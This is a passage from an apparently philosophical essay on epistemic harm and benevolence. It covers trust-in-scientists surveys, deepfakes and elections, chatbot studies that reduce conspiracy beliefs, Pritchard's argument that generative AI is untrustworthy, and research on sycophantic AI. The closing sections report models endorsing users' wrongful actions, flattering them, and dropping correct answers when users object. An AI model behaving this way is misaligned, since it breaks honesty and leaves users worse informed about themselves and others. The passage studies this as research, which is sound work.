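When half of the reports in the pool are lies, the pool is worthless. Each liar lowers the average as much as two guessers do, so guessers do more damage only if they outnumber liars by more than two to one. If Baehr is right that malevolence is rare, guessers probably do outnumber liars by that much. Frankfurt's view also gains some support once readers know who is lying and who is guessing, because on a yes-or-no question they can believe the opposite of what a consistent liar tells them but can learn nothing from a guesser.

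However, the calculation counts only one report per speaker, and organised malevolent speakers are heard far more than that. The tobacco industry persuaded journalists that they were obliged to present "both sides", so a small number of scientists reached a huge audience. It also chose a question on which people's lives depended. Carelessness is probably the bigger problem for most communities most of the time, but malevolence can do more damage on the few questions where somebody stands to gain a great deal from other people's ignorance.

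In practice, deliberate promotion of ignorance is often hard to tell apart from insouciance, or not caring about evidence. Leave campaigners claimed that Britain sent the European Union £350 million a week, a figure that ignored the money Britain got back. Cassam regards this as deliberate promotion of ignorance, but thinks some of the same people were also insouciant. The difference matters for the remedy, because a company's directors can decide to drop a policy of spreading doubt, but people can't start caring about evidence just by deciding to.

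### When kindness and knowledge conflict

Someone can care about other people without caring much about what they know. Suppose a doctoral student who is close to giving up shows a supervisor a chapter with a serious statistical error, and the supervisor, to be kind, lies and says it is fine. The student feels better, but the lie does epistemic harm because the student now has a false belief about the chapter and will base the next one on it.

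A supervisor who cared about the student's knowledge might still wait until the next morning to mention the error, or start with the parts of the chapter that work. Audience sensitivity may even require this, since exhausted people don't take much in. The student would find out about the error in time to correct it.

Kind lies also affect people who are never lied to. If students know that a supervisor praises every chapter, a student who has written a good one can't learn this from the praise. Praise from a sycophantic AI system is uninformative for the same reason.

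Unkind people sometimes offer useful criticism. A rival who wants to embarrass the student may find the statistical error that the supervisor was too kind to mention. But the rival has no reason to explain how to fix the chapter, or to point out a mistake that makes the student's results look weaker than they are.

Withholding evidence is harder to judge than lying, because nobody can tell a listener everything. Suppose a doctor treating a patient for high blood pressure knows that the drug occasionally has a serious side effect, but doesn't mention it because the patient worries a lot and might stop taking the drug. The patient may well be healthier as a result, but won't recognise the side effect if it appears and can't decide whether the risk is worth taking. Leaving out a dozen minor findings so that the patient could take in the important one would have helped the patient to understand.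 We can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the doctor would have left out the same information if the patient's knowledge were all that mattered.

Other things matter besides knowledge. A doctor may sometimes be right to put health first, and a patient may ask not to be told something. But people who withhold evidence for someone else's good can easily deceive themselves about their reasons. Sophia Auld's husband said that reading would do Douglass a great deal of harm by making him discontented and unhappy. In Baehr's view, this prediction was not irrational in itself, but Auld was wrong to conclude from it that Douglass should not learn to read. Auld also had an obvious interest in that conclusion. People usually don't know what others are keeping from them, so they have no chance to object.

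### Do people look for benevolence?

Sperber and colleagues hold that speakers' interests and honesty are a bigger problem for listeners than speakers' incompetence. If that is right, listeners should pay attention to a speaker's intentions, and even young children do. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that three-year-olds prefer a benevolent speaker to a malevolent one, but that children recognise lies only from about the age of four. Their ability to recognise lies from a speaker described as intending to deceive them kept improving over the next two years.

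The three-year-olds did not yet understand how lies work, so it is very unlikely that they avoided the malevolent speaker because they expected a lie. They may simply have preferred nice people. The studies therefore show that children look for kindness very early, but not that they look for people who want them to know things.

Research on adults has a similar problem. Hendriks and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, developed the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory to measure how laypeople judge experts, particularly online. People rate an expert on 14 scales between opposites, such as "competent" and "incompetent". Six of the scales concern expertise, four integrity and four benevolence. *Pre-service teachers' perceived value of general pedagogical knowledge for practice*, which used the inventory, gives "considerate" and "not considerate"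 as a sample item for benevolence, and the supervisor who lied about the chapter would probably score well on it.

People may not separate benevolence from honesty when they answer survey questions. The ratings in the study of trainee teachers fitted a model with three separate dimensions, but in *No harm in being self-corrective* the integrity and benevolence items formed a single scale, and people's answers across it were very consistent. That study comes closer to testing intellectual benevolence because it reports that the public found a researcher more trustworthy when the researcher was self-critical and intended to reform. Researchers who admit weaknesses in their work put their readers' knowledge ahead of their own reputation, although readers may see this simply as honesty.

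Adults seem to distinguish good intentions from friendliness. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* reports that trust depended more on whether people saw scientists as competent and moral than on whether they saw them as warm or assertive. Morality mattered most for scientists who work on contentious topics. But *'Follow the science'* summarises research in which trust in scientists was sometimes more closely tied to competence than to benevolence.

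*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest of these studies, with 71,922 respondents. Between November 2022 and August 2023, they rated scientists from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) on 12 items covering four dimensions.

| Dimension | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% thought scientists qualified to conduct high-impact research |
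| Integrity | 3.58 | 57% thought most scientists honest |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | 56% thought most scientists concerned about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% thought scientists paid attention to others' views |
| Overall trust | 3.62 | |

No country had low trust in scientists on average. Fifteen per cent of respondents thought that most scientists were not concerned about people's well-being, and 29 per cent chose the midpoint. So the public views scientists' intentions favourably, but clearly less favourably than their ability.

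These figures cannot show that people trust scientists *because* they think them benevolent, since the overall score of 3.62 is the average of the four dimensions and benevolence makes up a quarter of it by definition. The wording of the items also matters. According to *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, which describes the survey's data, respondents rated scientists from "not concerned about people's well-being" to "very concerned". A scientist who hid alarming results to keep the public calm could score highly on that scale. Comparisons between countries are risky too, because Cologna and colleagues could not establish that the same score meant the same level of trust in different countries, although they found that the items grouped into the same dimensions.

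The survey is even less informative about inquiry among scientists. Its respondents were judging scientists in general, and few would know whether a particular laboratory explains its data or a reviewer redoes the calculations. Scientists can also care about the public without being generous to colleagues, or the reverse. A cancer researcher may care deeply about patients, for example, and still keep useful data from a rival group. To learn whether benevolence helps scientists find things out, researchers would have to study how scientists treat one another. They could ask laboratories for the data behind their published papers and record how many sent files that a stranger could use.

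## The case that the category is too broad and the alarm about AI overstated

If a retiring scientist does epistemic harm by leaving old data unlabelled, then nearly everyone does epistemic harm every day. A friend who recommends a dull book takes up time the reader could have spent on a better one, and a teacher who spends an extra week on volcanoes leaves no time for rivers. Fleisher and Šešelja's definition, which includes any loss of knowledge or of the means of gaining it, seems to cover both. A sceptic could conclude that the concept is too broad to be useful, or could accept the concept but think that people exaggerate how much epistemic harm AI is doing.

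### Objections to the concept

Breadth alone is not a serious fault. Bodily harm is also a broad category, which includes both a stubbed toe and a lost leg, and doctors deal with this by judging how bad the injury is. A defender could exclude the dull book by counting only the loss of knowledge that someone could reasonably have expected to get, such as the results of a drug company's trials. Nobody can reasonably expect a friend to know the best book. But this makes harm depend on what people owe one another, which turns it back into wrong. It is better to keep the wide definition and accept that most epistemic harms are trivial. The objection is still partly right, because we learn very little from calling something an epistemic harm until we know who lost what, how much it mattered and what we are comparing it with.

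The term may also be redundant, because most of the standard examples already have a name. The drug company deceived doctors, Greenleaf treated Marge unjustly, and the archaeologists made an error. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) warns against the "neosemantic fallacy" of inferring from a new word that there must be a new kind of thing. The warning is about the word "deepfake", which usually means a realistic fake recording made with AI, but it could also apply to "epistemic harm".

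The redundancy objection fails because the older words do not fit every case. When guesses replaced half of the honest reports about the university's teaching policy, a well-calibrated reader needed about five times as many reports to reach the same confidence. This reader believed nothing false and treated nobody unjustly, and the guessers may not have meant to deceive anyone. "Epistemic harm" is a reasonable name for what went wrong. The objection is still a good reason to use an older word where one fits, since "the company deceived its doctors" is more informative than "the company did epistemic harm".

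Habgood-Coote similarly objects that words such as "infopocalypse" and "reality apathy" encourage people to ask whether everything is fundamentally broken or basically fine, and then to treat each failure as evidence for general pessimism. People can use "epistemic harm" this way too if they talk about harm to "our epistemic culture" without naming a practice or an institution.

The most troubling objection is that the concept could justify censorship. Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. If a false opinion harms everyone who comes to believe it, this principle no longer seems to protect that opinion. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* argues that fear of AI could lead to policies that limit free expression, and cites the European Commission vice-president Věra Jourová, who compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb.

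A defender can answer that Mill thought harm was necessary to justify using force, but not sufficient. A restaurant owner who ruins a rival by serving better food seriously harms that rival, but nobody thinks the police should step in. Mill also thought that silencing an opinion harms everyone, so anyone who wants to censor speech to prevent epistemic harm has to count the harm that censorship does.

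This reply works in principle, but even honest censors would probably miscount the harms. Officials can find people who believe a false claim, but when they suppress a true one, few people complain because the public doesn't know what it has missed. In 1970, for example, an official could have identified patients who gave up their antacids because somebody told them that bacteria cause ulcers, but not the patients whom that idea might have cured. Habgood-Coote also argues that talk of a "post-truth" crisis favours defending established newspapers, broadcasters and fact-checkers over reforming them. The censorship objection is still a reason not to let officials punish speech merely because they judge it epistemically harmful, but it doesn't show that the harm is unreal.

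### Whether people believe too much

Much of the alarm about AI assumes that people are easy to fool. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, disputes this in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that when people misjudge whom to believe, they more often reject good information than accept bad.

*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) draws on Mercier's work and cites a meta-analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, people were good at telling true news from false, but they were too sceptical of true news. The paper also cites research in which people preferred their own intuitions to what others told them, even when they had no reason to think themselves more reliable.

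Because most news from ordinary outlets is true, a little too much scepticism can lead readers to reject many true stories. Suppose a reader sees 950 true stories and 50 false ones, and believes 70 per cent of the true stories and 20 per cent of the false ones. The reader would believe 10 false stories and reject 285 true ones.

The meta-analysis is compatible with the finding that people are bad at detecting lies. Readers can compare a headline with what they already know, which helps against an implausible story but not against one like McLaughlin's, which she tailored to her audience. Mercier's claim is also a problem for anyone who uses it to dismiss the alarm. If people already reject too much, AI fakes could do damage without fooling anybody, by giving people another reason to doubt what is true.

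### What makes recordings trustworthy

The philosopher Regina Rini, who worries about this kind of damage, argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that sound and video recordings keep testimony honest in two ways. Sometimes a recording directly corrects a false statement. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a 1972 tape revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation. Rini thinks recordings do even more good by making people careful in advance. In 2017 Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, then admitted he had made none. Many observers believed Comey all the more, and Rini adds that Comey must have known, when he gave his account, that tapes might exist.

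Rini argues that recordings can do this because they resemble seeing for oneself. In a Berlin gallery, Rini once saw a nineteenth-century painting of a Greek temple in Sicily and felt that something about it was wrong. A photograph confirmed it. The painter had moved the temple to improve the composition. A painting is a kind of testimony, since viewers depend on the painter's skill and honesty. If anyone can fake a video, viewers will have to depend on its maker in the same way, and video will no longer serve as a check on testimony.

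Rini expects this to happen through public disputes over particular recordings, whichever side turns out to be right. In late 2018 the president of Gabon, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents claimed the video was a deepfake. It probably wasn't, but Rini notes the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

Habgood-Coote replies that recordings were never like seeing for oneself. Viewers rely on the people who make, edit and publish recordings, just as a cook who uses a kitchen scale relies on the people who designed and tested it. The philosopher Dominic Lopes points out that altering digital photographs has been easy for years and has not caused a catastrophe. He attributes this to the fact that where photographs serve as evidence, other professionals punish those who alter them.

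The history of photography supports this. In the 1860s William Mumler used multiple exposures to make photographs of customers with "spirits", which he sold, and the *New York World* asked in 1869, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 Eugène Appert pasted the heads of Paris revolutionaries onto pictures of actors to fake scenes of atrocities, which he sold as genuine. The editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that everybody fakes, and film-makers used toy boats to produce footage of naval battles in that year's Spanish-American War.

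Newspapers dealt with the problem through professional norms rather than better cameras. By the late 1890s journalists were starting to see themselves as a profession committed to facts, and "fake", until then a neutral word for a technique, became an insult. Press photographers adopted the same attitude. Some papers still printed invented pictures in the 1920s, but by then most photographers accepted a rule against them.

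Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes make video somewhat less reliable without changing the kind of knowledge it provides. If widespread faking made it impossible to learn from images, newspaper readers in 1898, when faked photographs were common, would have learned nothing from photographs.

This is a good answer to Rini's claim about perception, and Rini's evidence that recordings have made people more honest consists of examples, not measurements. But the history also shows that the repair took decades, in a small profession whose members had reputations to lose. That history is less reassuring about recordings made by people outside any profession. In 2018 a Japanese reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior finance official, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released a recording from her phone. Fukuda replied that he couldn't tell whether the voice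 was his because he only heard his own voice through his body. Hardly anyone believed him, and he resigned.

A newspaper might still be able to vouch for a reporter's recording, but a hotel cleaner with the same recording would have nobody to vouch for it. She might already get less credibility than she deserves because of who she is. Until recently, voices were hard to fake, which protected her whether or not anyone respected her. Norms among journalists cannot fully replace that protection, so Rini is right to worry about people in the cleaner's position.

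One of Habgood-Coote's supporting points is out of date. In 2023 it was reasonable to argue that convincing deepfakes took great skill and that most deepfakes looked clumsy. They have since improved so much that machines miss them too. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material. The argument about norms does not depend on the fakes being bad, but as fakes improve, people have to rely more on those norms.

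### AI and elections

Predictions of disaster from AI have most often been about elections. Simon and Altay argue that AI's effect on elections has been much smaller than people feared, and they give reasons to expect this to continue. A false video has to reach voters before it can mislead them, and most people get their news from a few sources they already trust. Using AI to make a video look better doesn't make the unknown account that posted it as credible as the BBC. People who consume a lot of misinformation usually go looking for it, and they could already find plenty before AI.

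Voters are also hard to persuade with any tool. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans vote in general elections. In another study, more than 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

According to Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of political content created with AI from the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read out typed messages. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that producing each of the other 39 without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

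The US midterms of November 2026 were a harder test, because campaigns used AI far more. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that spending on AI-generated adverts rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. One advert depicted the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, but he still won. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) notes that over 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Foreign operations did little better. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from their own circles.

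These results support Simon and Altay, but less strongly than the spending figures suggest. The Democrats won by a landslide that many polls had predicted, and there is no comparison group to show whether the Republicans would have done worse without the adverts. Many of the adverts were also too absurd to deceive anyone. One put Democratic politicians in ancient Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. We can therefore learn little from the midterms about fakes that voters can't recognise, which one Republican strategist expects by 2028.

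Votes are also a poor measure of epistemic harm. A Texan who believed the Bible video and voted for Talarico anyway still had a false belief about him. The communication researcher Saifuddin Ahmed told CNA that the greater threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot capture. That is true, but claims of such harm then need other evidence. A survey cited by KPBS found that 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. This measures worry, and the alarm itself may have caused some of it. Better evidence comes from experiments on suspicion and on how liars gain when people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

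Chatbots were fairly good sources of election information, though few people used them for it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8 per cent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In a separate audit, chatbots' answers about who could vote, and when, where and how, were mostly accurate 92 to 95 per cent of the time, although models did worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese. An error rate of 5 to 8 per cent is low for ordinary conversation but high for voting information, because a voter who goes to the wrong polling place may not get to vote.

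Chatbots also handled false claims better than many researchers had feared. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4 per cent of the time, though two models gave vague or hedging answers to around a fifth of them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that popular chatbots mostly rejected falsehoods spread by foreign states, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Researchers wrote these questions, and real users may ask in ways they did not test. But an account of AI's epistemic harms should also count the people who ask a chatbot about a rumour and learn that it is false.

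### Conversations that reduce false beliefs

The best evidence that AI can improve what people believe comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, doubted the common view that such beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence. They suspected that earlier attempts to correct them had failed because the evidence was too general. A leaflet about something else will not persuade a believer who is troubled by one detail of a building's collapse.

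In two experiments, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a conversation in which the model argued against the theory, using evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it, and the others to a conversation about an unrelated topic. Everyone then rated their belief again.

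The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 per cent, and the effect remained two months later. It occurred even among people with entrenched beliefs, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too. Simon and Altay add that the model did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme.

The study has since been corrected. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that *Science* issued an expression of concern after the researchers reported inconsistencies in their data. They had not applied their rules for screening participants consistently. Costello and colleagues gave 2,190 participants in their original abstract. Their September 2026 correction gives screened samples of 748 and 1,346, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. The reduction in belief is still about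 20 per cent, so the main finding stands.

A 20 per cent reduction in belief takes someone from 80 on the scale to 64, still above the midpoint. The psychologist Robbie Sutton makes this point in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, noting that most participants still believed the theory. He compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry, and thinks the needs behind the belief remain.

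Later experiments have found similar effects in harder cases. Rand, in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, reports a study of 1,224 US adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Talking to a model reduced this belief, and participants who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested theories that had just appeared after two crises, including the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief in these theories too, although the model had less established evidence to draw on. The evidence that the benefit carries over to later beliefs is mixed. In the Kirk experiment, people who had debated the model were no less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a later mass shooting,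 and there was only weak evidence that they became more sceptical of other popular theories. But their doubts about the Kirk theories lasted to some extent and were linked to lower belief in conspiracy theories afterwards.

*Just the Facts* (2026) changed one feature of the method at a time to find out why it works. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments. Rapport and storytelling did not seem to explain the effect.

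This suggests that persuaders have an advantage when the evidence supports them, which should reassure anyone who fears that AI can talk people into anything. That advantage may be limited because, as Simon and Altay point out, a model can also select true facts to support a dubious conclusion. The findings also weaken the case for censorship, since governments have less reason to remove claims if counter-evidence can reduce even entrenched belief in them.

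It is less clear how much these conversations would help outside an experiment. In the studies that Simon and Altay review, researchers paid people to talk to a model, and someone who distrusts AI companies may never start such a conversation. The 2024 experiment shows that many believers respond to evidence once they engage with it, but getting them to engage may be harder than persuading them.

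### AI for checking claims

Some people want to build AI tools that help whole communities reason better, not just individuals. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that most of the work of finding things out together is checking where a claim came from, what evidence it depends on, and what the best arguments are on each side. AI could make this clerical work easy enough to do routinely. For example, a tool that traced sources might show that twelve articles about a drug, which would otherwise look like independent reports, all rely on one small trial.

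Other proposals involve checking the AI systems themselves. Independent evaluators could publish how often each system makes false statements. They could also test whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with a system, which would reveal misleading answers even if every sentence in them was true.

None of these proposals has evidence comparable to that from the conspiracy experiments. Habgood-Coote would probably object that they treat a social problem as a technical one. The history of photography supports that objection, since photographs became more trustworthy when editors and photographers began to care about faking. The comment on Forethought's newsletter raises a similar difficulty, that noise and convincing fakes may lead people to recognise, correctly, that they can't easily tell what is true. They may then stop trying and side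 with their group. A tool that traces every claim to its source would be little help to such people.

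## Does inquiry need goodwill from an AI system, or only accuracy?

A reader who learns from an AI tool that twelve articles about a drug all rely on one small trial still has to decide whether to believe the tool. If a librarian had done the search, the reader might ask whether the librarian was competent and whether the librarian wanted the reader to get the right answer. The second question may also apply to an AI system because, unlike a thermometer, it selects what to tell each user. A bad selection can leave the user knowing less even when every statement is true.

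### Pritchard's argument

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that AI systems that produce text and images do not deserve trust as sources of information, even if they are nearly always right. The main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Trusting a source, whether it is a person or an object, involves relying on it.
2. Relying on a source is appropriate only if its answers are *safe*, meaning that they could not easily have been wrong.
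3. Knowledge also requires safety, so a true belief that could easily have been false is not knowledge.
4. Generative AI usually gives correct answers, but they could easily have been wrong.
5. Generative AI therefore does not deserve trust, and someone who believes a thing only because an AI system produced it does not know it.

The second premise depends on a difference between safety and a good success rate. Pritchard imagines a parachute that few people would trust, because although it opens 99 per cent of the time, a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump. For the third premise, Pritchard uses a lottery. A person who concludes from the odds that their ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but doesn't know it, because a few balls falling differently would have made the belief false. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know that their ticket has lost.

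Pritchard supports the fourth premise with "hallucinations", in which a system presents invented facts or sources as real. Another example is image recognition, where a system may describe one picture correctly and get another badly wrong, even though the two look identical to people. Pritchard attributes such errors to what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". The system is neither trying to get things right, as a confused expert is, nor trying to mislead, as a liar is. As evidence, Pritchard notes that the system usually withdraws a false statement as soon as the user objects.

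Pritchard separately argues that generative AI does not deserve the kind of trust we place in people, because an informant deserves such trust only if they believe what they tell people. In a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a creationist teaches evolution well because it is her job, though she believes none of it. Her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out. Pritchard thinks generative AI cannot believe its own output because it doesn't understand it.

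Pritchard also writes that the teacher's pupils can and should rely on what she teaches, so a source that lacks sincerity can still be a good one to learn from. In the AI case, the obstacle to knowledge is the lack of safety, which Pritchard accepts developers might fix in future systems. Although Pritchard is very critical of AI, the main argument therefore does not require a source of knowledge to have goodwill.

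The fourth premise is the weakest because it treats all of a system's answers alike. If a model names the capital of France correctly however users phrase the question, it could not easily have been wrong, but the same model might invent a reference to an obscure article. Pritchard could reply that users often can't tell which kind of question they have asked, since an invented answer looks just like a real one. That is a good reply, but it applies less to users who know where a system tends to fail.

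Withdrawn statements are also weaker evidence than they seem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 per cent of cases after the user disagreed. If models also give up correct answers, we can learn little from a withdrawal about how the system produced the first answer. But Pritchard then has a different reason to worry about safety, because a user's mistaken doubt can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

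Pritchard does not tell people to stop using AI. They can gain knowledge with its help if they check its output against other evidence, because their beliefs then no longer depend on the system alone.

### Whether a dependable instrument is enough

Reliabilists can reject the second premise because they think a source only has to be reliable, whatever it is like inside. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, noting that on reliabilist views a system needn't understand the truth as long as it reliably tracks it. Hardwig's 99 physicists depended on their detectors in this way, without needing goodwill from them.

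A reliabilist can also explain how AI differs from the lottery. The ticket holder has no information about the draw and would believe the same thing whichever numbers came up. An AI system's answer normally depends on text that people wrote about the subject, and would probably have been different if the facts had been different. The system is more like a newspaper that sometimes misprints the lottery result. The frequency of misprints matters a great deal, but if they are only occasional, readers who see the correct result can still know it.

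Accuracy alone seems to be enough for questions with short, definite answers, where an AI system can be compared to an instrument such as a thermometer. The comparison is less convincing when a user asks for advice or an explanation, because no reply can include every relevant fact. A thermometer also shows everyone the same reading, while a chatbot's reply can change with what the user seems to believe.

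### Good behaviour without a mind

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, set three conditions for trusting AI systems that search for and produce knowledge with little supervision. The conditions go beyond accuracy but don't require a system to have beliefs or feelings.

The first is competence. A system should distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and be able to explain why experts disagree when they do. It should also keep up with events. If it learns there is a new pope, for example, it should revise what it reports about the Catholic Church's views wherever those depend on who the pope is.

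The second is falsifiability, meaning people must be able to find out where a conclusion went wrong. The system should provide a record of its evidence, show how much weight it gave to conflicting findings, and state what would overturn its conclusion. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning current models write out can be a plausible explanation for an answer the model had already reached.

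Third, the system should behave as a virtuous inquirer would, avoiding false statements, being open about the limits of its knowledge and revising its conclusions when the evidence changes. A system that reliably does this meets the condition whatever its internal states are. Marchal and colleagues also want systems to serve people's long-term interest in understanding. For example, a system might ask a student what they think of the structure of their notes instead of offering to turn the notes into an essay, if the student wants that kind of help.

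This resembles how an intellectually benevolent person behaves, but without the motive. Researchers can test behaviour, but good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere only if whatever produces it is still present. A vain lecturer who explains things clearly to win applause may stop when jokes win more. Marchal and colleagues recognise something similar in current systems, which pursue accuracy largely because training rewards it.

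### Can a language model evaluate a claim?

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) think this kind of approach misses the main problem. They claim that language models have no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs. A model produces text one small piece at a time, each selected according to probabilities learned from other text. They compare this to a random walk through a network of words, in which nothing distinguishes a true continuation from a false one.

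One account identifies seven differences between human and machine judgement: perception, the parsing of situations, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of one's own uncertainty, and values. Awareness of uncertainty matters most here. People can notice that they might be wrong and suspend judgement. On this account, a model cannot, and its "I'm not sure" is only a likely sequence of words, not a report of its confidence.

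The description of how models produce text is broadly correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The probabilities come from a great deal of internal computation, which might distinguish truth from falsehood. Batista and Griffiths cite research that traced sycophancy to the later stages of this computation, where a user's stated opinion overrode facts the model had learned. The opinion could override those facts only if the model represented a difference between what the user believes and what is true.

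The abilities of AI systems also count against the strongest form of the claim. By late 2026 they had proved long-open mathematical theorems, and proof-checking software had confirmed some of the proofs. One wrong step can invalidate a long proof, so a system that only imitated the sound of mathematics would hardly ever succeed. Marchal and colleagues describe research tools that compare sources, examine their own intermediate reasoning and backtrack when they find a conflict.

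Some of this checking happens outside the language model, in the proof checker or the search engine, so the success may belong to the whole system. Marchal and colleagues report that models often misjudge the limits of their knowledge and express too much confidence. It is therefore more accurate to say that models can evaluate claims, though still unreliably, than to say they can't. A user who wants to know about a drug doesn't first have to decide whether this amounts to belief.

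Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that harm remains even when the answers are accurate. They use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. But a patient who accepts a doctor's word about a blood pressure drug hasn't evaluated the trials either, so if that is a harm, it predates AI. The worry is more serious for users who could have judged a claim for themselves and no longer try.

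### Agreement that people mistake for good advice

A system can also appear to show goodwill while leaving its users worse informed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this in conversations about personal problems. They first gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

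The researchers took one set of 2,000 requests from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault, but the models' replies still sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model's reply called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

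Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Everyone then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how these ratings differed between people who received sycophantic replies and those who received critical ones.

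| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants who had imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

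Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were more likely to say they would return to it. They often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

Agreement distorted people's sense of how right they were, but a warm tone alone made no difference. However, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The findings are compatible because rewriting a reply in a friendlier style leaves its content unchanged, while training a model to be friendly can change the content too.

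The experiments by Cheng and colleagues have some limits as evidence of epistemic harm. They compared endorsement with criticism, without a neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is better designed to separate these effects because its studies include a neutral AI, and two of them also include a challenging one. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised.

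It is also hard to say what someone in a quarrel ought to believe. The imagined quarrels at least had a community verdict, but nobody had judged the real ones. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, an exchange of letters in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human comparison is perfect, since people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They chose uninvolved third parties as the comparison because users often treat AI as neutral.

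The clearest epistemic loss is that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Users who ask for advice about a quarrel usually know their own side already, so what they most need is help seeing the other person's.

### How ratings produce agreement

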